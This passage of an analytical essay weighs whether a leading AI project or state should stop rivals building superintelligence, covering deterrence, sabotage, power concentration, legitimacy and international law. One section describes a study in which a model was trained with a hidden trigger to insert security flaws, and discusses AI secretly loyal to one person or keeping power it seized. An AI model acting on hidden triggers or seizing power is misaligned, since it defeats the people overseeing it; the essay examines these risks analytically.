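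They also question whether China is racing at all. They see less secrecy and fewer restrictions on the technology than in the nuclear arms race, and cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have created and promoted nearly all of the story that China is racing. China's public conduct doesn't rule out a secret project. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, an American plan to stop China could lead it to start racing.

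### When a rival would strike first

In the simplest case, a rival government would attack the leader roughly when *P* × *S* is greater than *K*. Here *P* is the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will subjugate it, *S* is the harm it would suffer from being subjugated, and *K* is the harm it would suffer from a war.

If *S* is 100 and the rival expects a limited war in which it would lose 30, it strikes once *P* passes 30 per cent. If it expects a nuclear war in which it would lose 90, it waits until *P* passes 90 per cent. A strike with only an even chance of stopping the leader's project removes half the danger, so the threshold for a limited war rises from 30 to 60 per cent.

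Katzke and Futerman think that a rival could persuade itself that a war would stay limited, especially if it used cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to expect restraint for now. Most officials will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which keeps *P* low. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which keeps *K* high, and nobody knows whether cyberattacks would stop a determined project. But *P* could jump if one country's AI were visibly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again to avoid falling permanently under a rival's power.

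Mild forms of prevention carry some of this risk too. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That was a moderator's judgement in a game, but both countries want Taiwan's chips, and China claims the island as its own.

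A leader that can do the same calculation knows roughly when its rival will be tempted to strike, and so has a reason to strike earlier. The rival knows this too, so each may attack out of fear of the other, even if neither wanted to dominate anyone.

### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". If one state tries to gain complete dominance through AI, they expect weaker rivals to sabotage the attempt, because those rivals would be in danger whether or not that state could control its AI. Since every state knows this, each should be deterred from trying.

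The sabotage would escalate in steps. States would begin by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that was not enough, they could openly launch cyberattacks on its power and cooling systems, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader could do little to protect itself. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in.

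Proponents of this balance accept that it needs upkeep. They say states should make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and leave them unfortified. States should also allow inspections, either by people or by AI systems that report only whether a site complies, to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

The risk of sabotage is a problem for a government that hopes to stop its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, for example, would provoke it. Such a project would be visible to satellites, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. They do not expect China to wait while the United States finishes the project and then dictates terms.

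Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, that the threat of attack is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Progress towards superintelligence has no obvious point at which an attack would be justified, and intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, in what Mazarr and his RAND colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

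He adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither had to attack first, whereas MAIM requires each side to attack before the other finishes building advanced AI.

Mazarr is most persuasive about bombing and least persuasive about quiet sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage hard to detect. But an attack that nobody notices may delay a project without deterring anyone. The leading project might conclude that it had been unlucky and start the run again.

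Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that neither side ever faces sudden defeat. That assumption becomes less safe if research keeps speeding up as it did at Anthropic this year. But if progress is that gradual, the leader might never gain enough power to carry out a plan to stop its rivals.

### What the racers can say in reply

Advocates of racing can accept much of this and still argue that rivals will race whatever the leader does. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and critics of a pause cite it as proof that American restraint would only help China. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing makes sense. In it, the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. It also thinks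 that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. A state that cares only about its own survival would then race and accept the 10 per cent risk.

The conclusion depends on the 20 per cent staying fixed. If the American project frightens China into starting its own, racing no longer removes the risk from China, and the United States faces the dangers of war and theft on top of its original 10 per cent risk. But if China has already decided to race, American restraint may achieve nothing. The case for racing is therefore much stronger against a rival that is plainly committed than against one whose intentions are unclear.

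Supporters of the plan can also argue that a large enough lead makes everyone safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take every precaution if its lead equals its rival's enmity (how much the rival minds losing), because the rival then gains nothing by cutting corners. Trager's finding that states far apart in capability compete less also supports this argument.

However, a rival with no hope of winning may stop competing if it can live with defeat, but may attack while it still can if it expects defeat to destroy it. Armstrong and colleagues do not allow for an attack, so they cover only the first response. The rival can also watch the lead grow. Today's lead is only a few months, so the leader would have to get through a long and dangerous period of near-equality before its lead was large enough to make rivals stop competing.

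### Whether rivals would believe a promise

If a rival's reaction depends on how bad defeat would be, the leader can try to make defeat less frightening. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want the winners to offer other countries a share of the benefits. The illustrative calculation of when a rival would strike put the harm from being subjugated at 100 and the harm from a limited war at 30. Suppose the leader promises good treatment, which would reduce the harm from defeat to 20. If the rival thinks the leader will keep its word with probability *b*, the expected harm from defeat is 100 − 80*b*. A rival that does not believe the promise at all strikes once the chance of defeat passes 30 per cent, as before. If *b* is 50 per cent, it waits until that chance passes 50 per cent. If *b* is 90 per cent, it never strikes, because it expects less harm from even certain defeat than from the war.

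A generous offer is therefore worth little unless the rival believes it, and the rival has good reasons not to. It would have to give up its AI projects now for benefits later, when the leader would be too strong for anyone to punish it for breaking its word. A future government might also refuse to honour the promise. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh the stakes when survival is at risk, and put their hopes in inspection. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but thinks they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

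A leader would be more convincing if it gave something up before its rivals did. It could admit inspectors to its own data centres, or hand over some of the benefits to rivals before they had committed to the rest of the deal. Plan B in *AI 2040* goes wrong partly because the American government refuses to admit inspectors. But a leader that lets others check and restrain it also gives up some of its power to stop them.

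Companies have a similar problem, and their governments complicate it further. A company can promise its competitors a share of the profits, but it cannot promise what its government will do with the AI. Competitors who trust the company completely might still fear the officials who could take it over.

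## What the leader might do with unchallenged power

If the leader's AI is aligned and no other project can build anything like it, the leader could end up running much of the world, even if it wanted only to avert a catastrophe. Rivals that gave up their AI would then have to trust the leader, and so would everyone who never had one.

### From controlling an AI to governing the world

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how this could happen without anybody planning it. A project that knows how to align an AI must decide what to align it with. It can write a constitution for the AI, but somebody has to settle unclear cases and decide when to amend the constitution. The obvious choice is the project's own board, which then has the final say over how the AI behaves. If the AI designs its successors, the board controls those too.

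After an intelligence explosion, the leading project would control everything its AI could do. Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and seize the resources of space. The project alone would decide whether to give power back, for example by publishing the model or handing it to political leaders.

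Forethought calls this speculative, and thinks it depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on how far one project can get without outside help. Competitors would normally end the project's advantage by catching up, but prevention stops them. A leader that had only disabled its rivals' data centres could not yet govern anyone. But if it kept improving its own AI while nobody else could, it would have years to gain the power to do so.

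A company is the least likely leader to gain unchallenged power, because its government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. The American government has already shown some willingness to intervene, twice restricting or delaying access to frontier models within five weeks, according to a July report in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A government has no such authority above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless it shared its AI. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would have the best claim of the three to speak for others, but it would also be the hardest for outsiders to pressure or stop.

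### How a few people could capture the winner

A world government run by many countries need not be a tyranny, but a few people might take control of the AI from the institution that is supposed to run it. The simplest way is to have an AI that openly obeys the person at the top. Forethought expects a private project to align its AI with either its chief executive or the company's ordinary decision-making. A chief executive whom the AI obeys is already close to being an autocrat. One who formally answers to a board could outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or start ignoring them. A president could get the same result by gradually replacing soldiers and officials with AIs that follow presidential orders, defending each replacement as a way to save money.

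The loyalty could also be hidden. A handful of engineers could train an AI to act as a faithful public servant until a particular person gave it a signal, and the government would then install it in its ministries and armed forces. If that AI helped to train the next one, it could pass the loyalty on. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model can be trained to respond to a simple hidden trigger. They trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

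If a small group alone could use the strongest AI systems, it might not need anyone else to install its AI. It could use those systems to plan a coup, break into military networks or design weapons while everyone else relied on older models. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that the top companies are developing models that some employees consider too powerful ever to release. While rivals can still build advanced AI, one of them may soon have something similar. If the leader stops them, whoever controls the leader's AI has exclusive access for as long as the ban lasts.

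All these routes weaken an old check on power, the ruler's need for other people's help. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers were visibly reluctant to use force, and lawmakers got in and voted within hours to end martial law.

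A rough calculation shows how much the number of helpers matters. Suppose a plot fails if any one helper refuses or talks, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. A plot with 1,000 helpers would almost never succeed. One with 100 would succeed 37 per cent of the time, and one with ten would succeed 90 per cent of the time. (Real plots can survive some refusals, and people are more likely to refuse when they see others do it.)

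Replacing the 1,000 people with 1,000 copies of one AI does not restore the check. The copies have the same training, so if one would go along with the plot, the others probably would too. But if the AI reliably refuses, the plotters lose their whole workforce at once. The outcome therefore depends heavily on a few training decisions that most people never see.

The plotters would also be taking a risk with their own AI. They could not ask ordinary staff to supervise it closely, because the staff might discover the plot. They would have to give it weapons and access to government systems, then trust it to hand over the power it had seized. If it was secretly misaligned, they would already have given it most of what it needed to keep that power for itself.

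### The case for trusting a well-meaning leader

Some leaders would never attempt a coup, and a very rich world would make it easier for them to be generous. If AI multiplied the world's output by 100, a leader could keep 98 per cent of it and still double everyone else's income, because the remaining 2 per cent would be twice what the world produces today. Even a fairly selfish winner might do that, since it would cost so little and make people less hostile.

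If somebody is going to win, it also matters whether that person is careful or cruel, and a decent leader who steps aside may let someone worse win. Some people have given up great power. George Washington resigned as commander of the American army in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797, when he could probably have won another term.

However, a leader who shares wealth may still keep all the power. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. Someone enslaved by a kind master still lives at the master's mercy. Abundance makes it cheap for a leader to pay everyone an income, but it doesn't reduce how much control the leader would give up by letting people overrule decisions. Washington lived among state governments, newspapers and rivals who could have resisted him, so his example is weak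 evidence of how a leader whom nobody can resist would behave.

The way people reach the top is another reason for doubt. The head of the leading project will have beaten many others who wanted the job, and people who dislike power seldom compete for it. Once the project is visibly ahead, it will also attract people who want to take it over. Even an excellent founder will eventually be succeeded. If each new leader has a 90 per cent chance of being trustworthy, the chance that ten in a row are all trustworthy is only 35 per cent, and a single bad one may prevent anyone else from succeeding them. A good leader could use this risk to justify never stepping down.

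Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can object, quit or vote against them. A leader who needs nobody loses that restraint, and may hear mostly from people who want favours. To stop others from copying its AI, the leader also has to hide how the AI works and what it can do, and this secrecy can hide abuses.

Even a kind leader will make mistakes. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because newspapers report the hunger and governments fear losing elections. In China after 1958, officials were afraid to contradict Mao's optimism about the harvest, and tens of millions of people starved. Other countries could see the result and avoid repeating it. If one project sets the rules for the whole world, there may be no other country left to show that a different policy works better.

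### What OpenAI's founders feared in each other

The founders of OpenAI argued about many of these problems in 2017, when they were planning to turn their small non-profit into a company. OpenAI (2024) published some of the emails while Elon Musk was suing it, so the selection probably favours its side. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He expected to appoint four members of a board of perhaps 16.

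Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, replied that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it should not create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AI, but this did not reassure them, because he had also said he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They feared he would keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary". This fear could be reasonable even if Musk was sincere, since he might have changed his mind once the company was close to succeeding.

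Musk had apparently argued that his partners' greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because the company would be much more important than any individual once it was on track to build such an AI. They also did not understand why Sam Altman, like Musk, cared so much about being chief executive, and they asked how AI connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from objecting sooner to the terms on control. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after they sent the email.

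The people involved shared a fear of dictatorship and had founded an organisation partly to prevent one. They had also worked together for almost two years, so they knew one another far better than the public can know the head of an AI company. If they could not agree on whom to trust, a promise from the winner of the AI race should not reassure outsiders much.

Altman became OpenAI's chief executive, and in November 2023 the board fired him. He returned within days, and a new board replaced the one that had removed him (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave if he did not come back. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff. A future board with an AI workforce might hold firm in the same situation, or a future chief executive with one might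 ignore the dismissal. Musk's lawsuit did not change who controls OpenAI, because a jury rejected it in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

### Handing decisions to the AI

A well-meaning leader who distrusts human rulers might prefer to let the AI decide. In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies quarrelled in public over this idea. Mills, citing people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, reported a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. Supporters argue by analogy that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. An old product slide revealed in a court case described the future Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

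Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman defended human agency. Amodei denied the same day that he wants such a handover. He wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern but thinks that letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

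Amodei's distinction is clear enough for cars and drugs, but it does not hold for prevention. An AI that enforces a worldwide ban on other AIs is both carrying out a task and governing, because it decides what billions of people may build. In his reply, Amodei wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". A leader that stopped every rival on its own authority would come very close to giving these up for the sake of safety.

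The quarrel also shows how little outsiders can learn about a leader's intentions. They have anonymous reports of what some employees believe, a denial from the chief executive, and criticism from companies that compete with Anthropic for customers. In January 2026 Amodei himself listed AI companies as a source of danger, just after authoritarian governments, and wrote that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

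### One project or several

Competition currently limits what an AI company can do with its power. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, argues that the companies want to escape it. Customers can easily switch to another chatbot, so each company has to keep spending enormous sums on better models. A pact to stop competing would break antitrust law, and cheap Chinese models would still compete with them. Doctorow suspects that talk of superintelligence is a convenient way to get the government to permit the pact and keep Chinese models out.

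The commercial motive is real, but the danger may be too, just as a drug company may profit from treating a disease that kills people. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for international tools to slow development if AI begins to escape human control. Still, Doctorow's charge makes it harder to trust a leader's judgement about when rivals have become too dangerous. Stopping them would give the leader a monopoly as well as a safer world, and the leader might not know which of these had motivated its decision.

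Keeping several projects going would preserve some of this competition. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that a merger would end the race between Western companies, but the benefit might be modest, because regulation could slow that race anyway and teams within one project can race too. They add that some competition helps safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

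The effect on competition with China is less clear. A merged American project could pool its chips, extend its lead and then slow down without losing it. But it would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to hold the American one back, for example by blockading Taiwan. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would also find it harder to pause when a pause mattered most.

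It is also unclear whether one project would be easier to protect from spies. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would attract more determined attackers. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to steal the AI and would have a stronger reason to try.

They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Outsiders would have worse access to advanced AI, because nobody would be competing to sell it to them. Fewer independent experts would be able to discover a hidden loyalty. The project would also be closer to the government, because the president could give one project more attention than each of several. A single project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, but it could later reverse that policy, whereas a company with competitors has to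 keep selling to survive.

Hadshar and Davidson compare having one Western AI project with having several, assuming China has its own AI in both cases. They call the overall answer "very unclear", but their best guess is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Stopping all rivals would leave only one project in the world. That would remove the foreign race that makes their answer so uncertain, but it would also remove the last outside competitor, so their main worry about concentrated power applies more strongly.

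Having several projects would not guarantee that power stays divided either, because they could collude or one could pull far ahead. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants to spread "personal superintelligence" as widely as possible so that a handful of companies and governments do not control the future. That would protect people from a single ruler, but it would also give careless and malicious people the powerful AI that stopping rivals is meant to keep from them. Cotra argues that keeping several companies level would limit each one's power, but that it would be hard to do and the tighter race would leave less time for safety.

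### Safeguards and who could enforce them

One of the two rules Cotra prefers would require an AI company to sell to anyone any model that it uses internally. The government and the company's critics and competitors could then all use the same model to defend themselves. But a company that ran 90 per cent of the copies itself and sold access to the rest would still have nine times as much AI labour as all its customers combined.

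This rule conflicts with prevention. A leader that sold its best model would help rivals build their own. If the model could design biological weapons or disable foreign data centres, the leader would be selling those abilities too. It could sell a version without them, but it would then have exclusive access to the abilities that matter most in a coup.

Cotra's other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. Anthropic already forbids Claude from helping anyone seize power illegitimately, but it can rewrite that rule unless the law requires it. A legal requirement would do less to restrain a government that writes the laws. A president with a compliant legislature could get an emergency law passed and order the AI to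 enforce it.

Both rules need an outsider to check compliance, as Cotra notes. Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that fired Altman, wants outsiders to assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes her concern that companies would rush any test required before a release in their eagerness to launch. Regular audits would also cover models that a company uses but never releases. If the leader had stopped its rivals from building advanced AI, however, the auditors might have only weak AI of their own, so they might need the leader's AI to help them check that same AI for a hidden loyalty.

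Dividing control among several parties depends less on finding out what the AI is secretly like. Forethought suggests a coalition of democracies with a fixed share of the votes for each country, weighted so that small countries do not get far more than their populations justify. The shares have to be fixed because AI may make it possible to create digital citizens, and if votes followed population, a country could win control by creating more of them. Over time, though, the fixed shares might no longer match the countries' populations.

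Forethought would also make the arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Its model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Under the interim agreements of 1964, an American company, Comsat, managed the system and had about 61 per cent of the votes. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 gave other countries more say. The United States had good reason to accept this because international telephone calls required other countries' cooperation, whereas a project with a superintelligence might not need other countries at all.

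A time limit on power can fail when the ruler no longer needs anyone's consent, as it did in ancient Rome. For about three centuries, Rome appointed dictators in emergencies for no more than six months, and they stepped down. Sulla, in 82 BC, and later Julius Caesar took the office without that limit, each backed by an army loyal to him personally. Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, opens *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) with James Madison's question about whether written limits, which Madison called "parchment barriers", are enough to hold back power. The table lists who could enforce each safeguard.

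| Safeguard | If the winner is a company | If it is a government | If it is a coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling every model used internally | Its government | Suppliers of chips it still needs | Members that supply the chips |
| Models that obey the law | Regulators with access to the training | Courts, while the army obeys them | Members that can inspect the training |
| Regular audits | Its government | The legislature, or foreign inspectors already on site | Inspectors from other members |
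| Divided control | Its government, and perhaps its board | Other branches that can cut off the AI | Members with data centres on their own soil |
| An expiry date | Its government | Voters and courts, while the army obeys them | Members that can withdraw their compute |

A company is fairly easy to restrain, because its government appears in most of that column, unless the company has already become stronger than the state or the state wants to use its AI for the same purpose. A government is the hardest to restrain, because most of the people who could do so are its own citizens and officials, and it may be replacing the officials with AI. A coalition can restrain itself only if its members keep something that the others need. Before it wins, any of the three may accept limits in return for the foreign chips, electricity, skilled staff and political support it needs. Once its AI can build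 and run chip factories, the leader has much less reason to keep the bargain.

Members of a coalition could therefore spread the data centres across their territories from the start and give each member a switch that stops the whole system. But a member might use its switch for a bad reason, such as winning a trade dispute, perhaps while the AI was stopping a dangerous project. If five members each had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing this in a given year, the chance of a needless shutdown that year would be about 23 per cent. Requiring three of the five to agree would reduce it to about 0.1 per cent. But if three members then conspired to seize control, the other two could not switch the system off.

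## Who has the right to decide

Safeguards could make a winner's power less dangerous, but they would not show that the winner was entitled to take it. A surgeon who removes a tumour without the patient's consent has done wrong, even if the operation saves the patient's life. Likewise, a leading project might stop every rival, avert a catastrophe and give up its power on time, and people could still ask what gave it the right to decide for them.

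*Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane's paper on who may authorise military force across borders, calls an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule. People then have a reason to follow a rule because that institution made it, whether or not they like the rule. Legitimacy differs from justice, since people can accept a parliament's authority while thinking many of its laws unfair. It also differs from legality and popularity, though popularity matters in practice because governments resist a ruler they consider illegitimate. A leading AI project that had the right to stop its rivals could therefore still start a war by exercising it.

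### The case for acting without permission

Nate Soares (2022) gives the strongest defence of acting anyway in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. Soares works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the Singularity Institute. He would like a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of advanced AI. Since none exists, he argues, the job of preventing a catastrophe "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero". He thinks that if that group holds back, everyone dies and nobody gets to decide anything.

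Soares agrees that a small group must not decide the future. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals for 2,000 years. The group should therefore end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He expects this to be manageable, because nobody would be in a hurry by then, and because people able to save the world would probably be willing to share control of it. The second reason is weak, because building the best AI takes technical skill and money, and OpenAI's founders had plenty of both without trusting one another with control. Somebody would also have to choose the process, and any choice would favour some people's values over others'.

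The defence is stronger than it may look, because the reckless developer has not asked anyone's permission either. A passenger does not need to hold a vote before grabbing the wheel from a drunk bus driver. A company that runs even a small risk of killing everyone is deciding for billions of people, and stopping it may require less authority than going ahead would. But the leader is building the same kind of system, so its rivals could consider it reckless too and claim the same right to stop it.

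Soares's argument also assumes that the world has no time to organise anything better. A commenter defending his post thought that AI might go from matching the best human scientists to far surpassing them within one to five years, too fast to build new institutions by consensus. Another reader replied that arms-control treaties can be quick. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and countries signed one in 1972, while the New START nuclear treaty took about two years. The biological treaty is a poor model, since it had no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. New START had inspections, but the United States and Russia had decades of practice. A project with a seven-month lead can't finish a two-year negotiation if it starts only when its AI is ready, but lack of time is much less of an excuse if it saw the problem years earlier and never tried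 to negotiate.

### Emergency powers

Most people would accept a hiker breaking into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard if the hiker had no other shelter, did no more damage than necessary, left when the storm ended and paid the owner afterwards. Plans for emergency action against AI projects tend to include similar conditions. One such plan is *Article XII* of a draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It would let a state use cyberattacks or military force against a project that was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty.

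To justify stopping a rival on grounds of necessity, the leader would have to show that the rival's project threatened a catastrophe and that no lesser measure would prevent it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. This estimate is for AI as a whole and does not show which project will fail or when. The leader may also have helped to create the emergency by racing. A state cannot plead necessity under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility if it contributed to the situation it wants to escape.

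*Article XII* makes force a last resort, to be used only after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it waives these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". During an intelligence explosion, every situation would be time-sensitive, so the waiver could cover nearly every case in which a leader wanted to use force.

Melting every GPU would fail a test of proportionality, because most GPU owners threaten nobody. The narrower ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would still be broad. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already exceeded about fourfold, and require anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. Whether such limits are excessive depends on the danger. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of killing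 eight billion people, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, and a leader could call a very bloody war proportionate. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000. The test therefore does little to restrain a leader that can choose its own estimate of the danger.

**A time limit.** The blizzard ends, but people will be able to build dangerous AI for as long as they have the chips and the knowledge. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. A halt that long is a form of government, and after a year or two the project can no longer say it had no time to ask others. Under *Article XII*, an attack must stop once its target no longer poses a threat, but the attacker's own statement is one accepted way to establish this.

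**Accountability.** *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), an earlier paper by Buchanan and Keohane, proposes the most demanding form of accountability. A state that wants to attack a threat that is not yet imminent must first present its evidence to the Security Council and sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. An impartial body later checks the state's claims and imposes penalties if they were wrong. States that blocked a justified attack face penalties too. Because a powerful state might refuse to pay, it could deposit the money in advance. A leader whose AI made it far stronger than everyone else would have to deposit something more useful than money, such as control over some of its data centres.

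Even an honest review might not settle whether stopping a rival was justified. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, inspectors could search for the weapons and report that there were none. But if the leading project destroys a rival's unfinished AI and no catastrophe follows, reviewers may be unable to tell whether the AI would have caused one.

A short halt could plausibly meet all five conditions if the leader targeted a few named projects, had tried to negotiate, and had already given others some power over it. A permanent worldwide ban that one project imposed in secret would fail at least three.

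### The unilateralist's curse

When anyone in a group can act alone, whoever is most optimistic about the action decides for the whole group. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem. Suppose that five AI projects could each stop all the others, and that doing so would be a mistake. Each project means well, judges the matter independently and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one acts is then 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5). With ten projects, it is 65 per cent.

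A real example is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done this but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse can affect even a leader so far ahead that no one else can act. If the leader decides against stopping its rivals, another project may overtake it and face the same choice. This can repeat until one leader decides to stop its rivals.

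The curse is also an argument for prevention. If any one of ten companies can build superintelligence, the most optimistic of them will decide when it is safe enough to build. A treaty that binds all ten would solve this. If one company stopped the other nine instead, the decision would rest with the company most optimistic about enforcement, which may also be the one most optimistic about building.

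Bostrom and colleagues offer three kinds of remedy:

1. The group can share its evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. A leading project would be reluctant to do this, because it would warn its rivals and might reveal how its AI works.
2. Each member can distrust its own enthusiasm. Before acting, it should ask how good the action would look if everyone else had studied it and declined. In one version of their model, the action's true value and each member's error both have a standard deviation of 1. A member who is alone should act on any estimate above zero, but one of two should wait for 0.54 and one of four should wait for 1.
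3. Each member can defer to the group, by following existing laws, holding a majority vote or acting only if it believes that a majority would approve.

In the example of five projects, a majority vote goes wrong only if at least three make the same mistake. The chance of that is 0.9 per cent, compared with 41 per cent when each decides alone. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, but companies that hire from the same small circle and read the same essays may well make the same mistakes.

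It is hard to decide who should vote. If only the AI projects voted, the rivals would be voting on whether they themselves should be stopped. The vote would also exclude everyone who could have built advanced AI but thought it too dangerous to try, which would bias the result towards the optimists. Bostrom and colleagues raise this difficulty and consider giving a vote to everyone the decision affects, which for advanced AI would be the entire world. They also warn that obeying national law may only move the problem from projects to countries, because the most optimistic country will then be the one to act.

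*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who ignored the majority, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, have done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether following their advice in the past would have made the world better. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that later checks usually limit the harm. For example, a chemist can propose a promising drug that might have side effects, because it will go through years of trials designed to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he describes future AI as all three. Tubman and Schindler rescued particular people from an obvious evil, and the harm from a mistake would mostly have been their own deaths. But if a project wrongly attacked every AI developer on Earth, no later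 check would catch the mistake.

### What the law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions: the other state consents, the Security Council authorises the force, or a state is defending itself against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would count as an imminent attack on the United States. If they are right, the United States could not lawfully bomb a Chinese data centre to prevent something its AI might do next year.

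The law on covert sabotage is less clear. Corn and Jensen think that secretly corrupting a rival's training data would probably not amount to force. They think it could still break a separate rule against coercing another state in matters that are its own to decide, depending on the saboteur's aim. Slowing a Chinese project down might be lawful, unless the aim is to dictate what China may do. Stopping China from building advanced AI at all is much closer to dictating.

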